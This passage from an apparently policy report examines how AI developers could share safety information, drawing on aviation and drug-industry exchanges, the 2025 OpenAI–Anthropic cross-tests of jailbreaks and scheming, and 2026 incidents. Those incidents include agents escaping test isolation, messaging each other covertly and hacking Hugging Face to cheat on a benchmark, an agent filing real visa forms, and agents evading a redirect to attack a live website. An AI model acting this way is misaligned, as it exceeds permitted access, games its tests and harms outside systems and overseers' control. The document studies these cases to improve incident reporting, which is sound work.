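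Sandhaus and colleagues recruited a small sample through personal networks, which may have favoured people more willing to talk, and they had no comparison group of companies that did share. Even so, the study is useful evidence about which of the eight differences matter most. Companies with visible accidents and a regulator still kept their data private when the records exposed their engineering and the reward for winning was large. AI developers have both problems, usually to a greater degree.

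Rivals may also benefit from one another's accidents in such a market. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California suspended the company's permits. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, while its competitor Waymo kept expanding. An airline crash frightens passengers away from other airlines too, whereas Cruise's accident left Waymo with one fewer competitor. If AI developers expected a similar outcome, the fear of a shared loss of reputation would give them less reason to cooperate.

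Interviewees in the study were more open to arrangements that did not hand their records to rivals. Some preferred academic partners, and one described companies jointly training a model, as MELLODDY's members did. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest building dangerous road scenes into a shared simulator. The engineer's company could contribute a scene in which a rider lies in the road after a collision, and every other company could test its own cars on it without seeing the original recording or the labels. AI developers could similarly share simulated workplaces in which an agent has an incentive to break its rules.

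### Airlines and drug companies had these problems too

Missing trust, shared formats and legal protection are poor reasons to think that AI developers cannot cooperate, since the older exchanges had to build all three. In early 1975, pilots feared the regulator, airlines had no common pool for their records, and no federal law yet protected voluntary reports from public release. NASA's system nevertheless opened within seventeen months of the TWA crash near Dulles. Drug companies had no shared vocabulary for tissue damage when eTOX began, and their lawyers still worry about liability.

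Aviation and drugs are successful cases of data sharing, and studying only successes leads people to underestimate the obstacles. Self-driving companies could have followed the airlines' example but did not. AI regulators also have less to offer companies in return for reports. In 1975 the FAA could already suspend a pilot's certificate, so it could offer to waive that penalty for pilots who reported. Many of the penalties that AI regulators could offer to waive are new or still only proposed.

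### Which differences will fade

The regulatory gap looks the most likely to close, since California and the EU already collect reports and Congress is considering a national system. Officials will then have to decide whether to use their new powers to reward firms for being candid. Counts of common harms such as fraud should also improve as records accumulate and courts and insurers argue over causes, but counts of catastrophes will improve only if some occur.

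The number of developers could grow if training becomes cheaper, which would make anonymity easier, or shrink to a few if costs rise. Relations with China depend on politics that no data-sharing exchange can control. Models will probably keep changing quickly, but developers can adapt by keeping full records and designing tests that still work when models change.

Frontier AI is likely to keep differing from pharmaceuticals and aviation in two ways. A general-purpose model that knows enough biology to help a researcher also knows things that could help an attacker, so tests of how dangerous the model is will continue to measure how capable it is. As long as models are useful to criminals and hostile states, someone will also want to exploit the weaknesses that developers report to one another.

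The value of being first is harder to predict because it depends on a belief about the future. If American developers' lead stays as short as Meserole's testimony suggested, they may doubt that being first would bring a lasting advantage. Their secrets would also lose value sooner, so a finding too sensitive to share in January might be safe to release by July.

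## Sorting AI safety information by how it could be shared

AI developers hold at least six kinds of safety information, and a channel that suits one kind can be a bad choice for another.

The table gives the design that seems to fit each kind best:

| Kind of information | What a rival gains in safety | What a rival could learn about capability | Who should not see it | Best design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
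| Attacks on safeguards | It can block the attack before anyone uses it | Little | Criminals and hostile states, until developers have a fix | Members' channel, then publication |
| Near misses in testing and internal use | It learns of a failure before having one | Some, especially about unreleased models | Attackers, enforcement officials, the recipient's product teams | Trusted third party, which sends out warnings without names |
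| Test methods | It finds faults that its own tests miss | Little | Anyone who might train a model on the questions; the public, for weapons tests | Open publication, with a third party keeping some questions secret |
| Test results | It learns which hazards are close | A lot before release, little afterwards | Rivals, until release | Regulator only, then publication |
| Misalignment findings | It can look for the same behaviour in its own models | Little, if the finding leaves out how the developer trained the model | Almost nobody | Open publication |
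| Safety training techniques | It can make its models safer | Often a lot | Rivals, for a limited time | Publication after a delay |

Attack reports and test methods are the easiest to sort because, like the kidney markers, they are tools that reveal little about the product. Near misses need a third party to count them, because an engineer who receives one odd report through a members' channel will probably file it and forget it.

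### The hard cases

If a developer sends an unreleased model's dangerous-capability score only to a regulator, its rivals get no warning. The regulator could warn them without revealing the score by sending an alarm when any developer's model reaches a set threshold. Suppose a test of weapons knowledge has ten steps, and six developers privately report how many steps their best models complete. The regulator tells all six when a model first completes at least seven. The other five then know that they may soon need stronger safeguards, but not whose model it was or whether it completed seven steps or nine.

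The regulator would have to stick to one threshold, because a series of alarms at six, seven, eight and nine steps would reveal the leader's progress almost as well as the scores would. Even with a single alarm, the other five firms would learn that they are behind, but that seems acceptable because most of them will have guessed it already.

Misalignment findings, such as evidence that a model deceives its testers, reveal little about capability, but they are hard to share because they can embarrass the developer. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay that draws on conversations with current and former employees, quotes a former OpenAI policy researcher who found it much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Another OpenAI researcher said the company published most of its research on catastrophic risks. The essay describes parts of itself as speculative, and these accounts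 are too few to show how much the companies hold back.

AI models learn from public text, so a model trained on many accounts of AI systems misbehaving might come to predict that it will misbehave too. This is the one respectable argument for secrecy here, but developers can filter such accounts out of their training data, which takes much less effort than leaving every other developer to discover the same fault.

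Safety training techniques are the hardest to categorize. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a way to make models behave as people wanted. It also made chatbots good enough to sell, so a company that shared the technique for safety reasons would have helped its rivals build better products too.

A rough test is whether customers would notice the improvement in harmless everyday use. If a technique only makes a model refuse questions about weapons, its developer loses little by publishing at once. If it makes the model more useful in general, a delay is a reasonable compromise. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind was holding some "strategic" papers for six months. That is about as long as the lead over foreign models that Meserole described to Congress, so keeping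 the technique secret would give its developer much less of an advantage by the end. Waiting is harder to defend if another developer's model already has the fault that the technique fixes.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic shared test results without exposing unreleased models. Each ran its own internal safety tests on models the other had already released, and they published their findings at the same time in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of four OpenAI models. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through the public API, which any paying customer can use. Both companies relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would have blocked the tests.

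OpenAI's main findings were:

| What OpenAI tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 all scored a perfect 1.000 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (60 forbidden requests, each in about 20 versions) | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than the Claude models; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse |
| Answering difficult factual questions | Claude models declined up to 70% of them; o3 and o4-mini declined fewer and gave more false answers |
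| Scheming, or pursuing a goal by deception | o3 and Sonnet 4 did it least; Opus 4 did worse with its reasoning switched on |

Anthropic's tests found no serious misalignment in any model, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* concluded that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally resist jailbreaks better than ordinary chat models. Since o4-mini is a reasoning model, its result shows that this does not hold on every test.

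OpenAI used a program to grade the answers in the jailbreak tests. After reading a large number of them, its staff concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models. One request asked how a landlord could keep out families and disabled people without appearing to discriminate. The program passed Sonnet 4, which refused, but failed Opus 4, which explained how to choose tenants lawfully. Anyone who had received only the scores would have concluded that Claude was easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's reasoning models.

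#### What each company gave up

Each company let a competitor publish its models' failures and revealed some of its own tests, but neither had to hand over a model's weights or training data. OpenAI's report prints sample prompts and passages of Claude's written reasoning. The companies gave up little by sharing this, mainly because the models were already on sale and a determined rival could have run many of the tests anyway. But a competitor's access is easy to cut off, and Anthropic later withdrew OpenAI's in a dispute over its terms of use.

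The benefits were modest too. OpenAI said the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on, though some of Anthropic's scenarios, such as those on whistleblowing, were new. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results appeared, so the results described models it was already replacing. OpenAI thought common testing software would make another round easier.

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had come close to repeating the exercise. They do not appear to have published results from a second round.

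#### Exchanging tests and exchanging data

Airlines send ASIAS recordings of what has already happened, whereas an AI developer can give a rival a test that the rival runs on its own models in private, without telling anyone the result. This makes a test much easier to share, but the developer who wrote it may learn nothing in return. In the 2025 exercise, the companies kept control of their own tests and gave each other access to their models, so each learned how its own models did on tests it had not designed.

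Two separately designed sets of tests can also help a developer estimate how many faults both sets have missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish by catching two samples and seeing how many individuals turn up in both. If one set of tests finds A faults, the other finds B, and M faults appear in both, then

estimated total = A × B / M.

Suppose a developer's tests find 20 faults in a model and a rival's find 15. If 12 of the faults are the same, the estimated total is 25. Together they have found 23, so about two remain undiscovered. If only six are the same, the estimate rises to 50, and about 21 remain undiscovered. The method assumes that the two sets of tests are independent. Researchers who read the same papers tend to look for the same faults, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

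Tests detect only the kinds of failure their designers thought to look for, so developers also need records of other failures. OpenAI had one such failure, a serious one, in 2026.

### Turning the Hugging Face break-in into a confidential report

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them as agents in isolated virtual computers, with weaker safeguards than its products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents escaped this isolation, reached the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and took full control of at least one.

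The agents were mainly trying to cheat by finding the answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents were supposed to be working separately but had found a way to leave one another messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. Some agents objected that the attack was unauthorised and refused to take part. Others had doubts but carried on after another agent told them to.

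OpenAI's staff had seen unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. But the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the messages or their significance. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and the company publicly identified itself on 21 July.

The break-in harmed another company, so it was an incident rather than a near miss. What the staff saw in May was a near miss. The full episode still makes a good test of de-identification because OpenAI has published so much about it. This is roughly what OpenAI could have told a trusted third party, and what the third party could have passed on:

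| Item | Confidential report | Version for other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Source and date | OpenAI, May to July 2026 | A developer, mid-2026 |
| Model | An unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a smaller role | A highly capable model |
| Task | 898 hacking tasks, 198 of them never solved | A hard test with many tasks that may be impossible |
| Safeguards | Weaker than in OpenAI's products; no monitoring of the agents' reasoning | The same, without the name |
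| What happened | Agents exchanged messages, reached the internet and broke into OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems | Agents exchanged messages, reached the internet and broke into internal and outside systems |
| Technical method | Full details | Removed |
| Early signs | Staff saw messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders handling a problem on 5 July did not know about the messages | Staff saw both about six weeks before the break-in, but the warning did not reach the people who needed it |
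| Likely causes | Training had rewarded some cheating; agents kept trying impossible tasks and trusted other agents' instructions | Unchanged |
| What would have helped | Monitoring the agents' reasoning; rewarding them for stopping safely; clear rules on who can halt a test | Unchanged |

#### Could other developers name the source?

Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agents' actions but at first still did not know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. A report that mentioned only a break-in at an outside company would therefore have fitted at least three of the Frontier Model Forum's six members.

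Other developers would still have a good chance of guessing which company filed a report. Any member that receives a report can rule itself out, so even a blind guess among the other five is right 20% of the time. For an airline guessing among 45 others, the figure is about 2%. Engineers also change jobs and talk to friends at other companies. Once Hugging Face had announced the break-in, readers could have matched a report about agents that broke into an outside company in mid-2026 to that case. OpenAI's name was public within days.

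One attempt to mask a lab's identity did not last long. In August 2026 OpenAI described a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents exceeded the permitted limits 19 times. Two of the cases involved an OpenAI model, and OpenAI attributed the rest to "another lab". In October the institute and Anthropic both published accounts of how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had misbehaved in what was apparently the same test.

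De-identification would therefore do little more than keep the name out of a leaked document. Besides limits on use, contributors would need legal protection like that given to pilots under ASAP.

#### Would it still be useful?

The most useful parts of the report would still be useful with OpenAI's name removed, and rivals could easily act on them. Any developer can check whether it monitors internal tests as closely as its products. OpenAI was monitoring its agents' reasoning in many other settings, and later calculated that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In a later test, adding the instructions and software that surround its public chatbot reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

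If the technical method is removed, other developers that use the same vulnerable software may not learn of the flaw. The software's maker is the right recipient for the method because it can fix the flaw for every customer, and OpenAI did notify one such company. The same event can produce a security notice for the software maker and an account of the agents' behaviour for other developers.

It is harder to decide how to describe the model. If rivals hear that OpenAI has an unreleased model of a certain size, they learn something about OpenAI's progress. But if the report describes it only as "a highly capable model", they can't judge whether their own models are advanced enough to do the same. A third party could solve this by stating whether the model was more capable than any on sale at the time, without giving its size.

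#### The report that would have mattered more

A much shorter report in late May might have done more good than this one. It could have said that agents working on separate tasks had found a way to leave one another messages and had reached the internet despite restrictions, and that no outside system was known to be affected. Readers could not have traced it to a public event, because there had not been one yet. Other developers could then have checked their own tests for the same two problems.

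A host might soon have had something to compare it with. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website in May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy would not load, so it used the real one. None of the applications went through, and Anthropic disclosed the episode in October.

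That same month, the testing firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents tried to break into the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, and impersonated its staff. When Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, they worked out that it was a copy and twice returned to the real one. Neely (2026) describes the case in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*.

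In all three episodes, agents facing a broken or very difficult task turned to the real internet to find a way to complete it. Three cases are enough for an analyst to suspect a pattern, and two of them had begun by the end of May. An exchange might have connected those two in time to prevent the July break-in, though it isn't clear how soon Anthropic noticed the visa applications. No developer working alone could have compared the cases.

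### Who could run the exchange

Trajectory and Epoch published their accounts of the October case on the same day, though no regulator had required either to publish. Epoch also proposed three minimum standards for testing firms: consent from anyone whose systems a test might touch, active monitoring during the test, and a full report afterwards. Neely thinks voluntary records like these will come first and regulation will follow, as happened when insurers paid for ship inspections through Lloyd's Register and for electrical testing through Underwriters Laboratories.

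Neely concedes that two reports are thin evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect. A bigger problem is that, by Neely's own account, each organisation behaved well because it knew the other would publish. OpenAI faced no such pressure over what its staff had seen in May, because nobody outside the company knew about it. Insurers would be poorly suited to collecting reports of near misses like that one, because a developer would expect a candid report to raise its premium.

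#### Governments

Kolt and colleagues proposed that governments collect the reports and send information only to developers that contribute. This would discourage free riding, but a developer could qualify with a few trivial reports, and a small developer with nothing to report might miss a warning it needs. Under a better rule, governments would send urgent warnings to every developer that can keep them secure and reserve detailed analysis for contributors.

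Kolt and colleagues also suggest that separate agencies might receive reports on cybersecurity and biology. Each agency would understand its own reports better, but might miss causes that span more than one field. The Hugging Face break-in looked like a cybersecurity matter, but many of its causes lay in how OpenAI had trained its models.

The US government has begun to build its own reporting channel. After Anthropic's disclosure about the visa forms, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process. Hoefer argues that a shared factual record will make AI harms easier to deal with, but if only officials can read the record, it won't help the engineers who could prevent the next incident. Developers may also be wary of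 reporting incidents to a department that buys AI for the military, much as pilots were wary of the FAA in 1975.

Others want governments to investigate as well as collect reports. GovAI points out that the public has learned of recent incidents from companies, victims, outside researchers and government evaluators, and that EU rules do not require an independent investigation. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed mandatory incident reporting and independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in AI regulation. An investigation would provide much better evidence than a company's own summary. Investigators should work separately from the exchange, though, because developers will say less to a host that might investigate them.

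Lawrence Wong presented Singapore's proposed pilot on 28 October at a virtual leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland, AsiaOne reported. The pilot could carry warnings across borders where companies cannot easily share them directly, but participating governments could pass on only what developers had already told them.

#### Industry and outside evaluators

The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) has the widest scope. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, put the plan out for comment in August (Antipov, 2026, *Linux Foundation представила SAFE*). Its breadth is its main weakness, because a secret shared among more than 120 organisations would probably leak. SAFE could therefore circulate lessons about how agents behave, but not working attacks. Its backers include NVIDIA, which sells chips to many of the developers whose failures SAFE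 would record.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) concentrates on direct exchanges between developers, with bodies like the Forum in a complementary role. Developers could test one another's models, share incidents and near misses, and pool computing power for safety work. Two companies can cooperate more closely than a large group and make binding commitments to each other. But six developers form 15 pairs, and no one would see a pattern spread across several pairs. Felstead's own main worry is that antitrust law will deter the companies from cooperating.

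Outside evaluators are another possible host because they already test several companies' models. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with such groups, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science. An evaluator that relies on developers for access may hesitate to publish a warning that would annoy them. Evaluators can also cause incidents, as Trajectory did, and a host should not be the only judge of its own mistakes. The planned standards authority would also depend on the companies it assessed if they controlled its budget.

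The best candidate is probably a non-profit that does for AI what MITRE does for airlines. It would need public money or fixed fees, so that no developer could cut its funding over an unwelcome finding. Its staff should be able to read the original logs, and it should have no power to fine anyone and no models to sell. A law should protect what developers tell it in confidence. No such body exists for frontier AI, and setting one up could take years.

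Developers could pool some records now. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each publicly admitted that their models attacked real systems during testing. They could remove the attack methods from the logs of those episodes and give the logs to one group of outside analysts. Because the companies are already linked to these events, sharing the logs would expose less than sharing almost any other record they hold.
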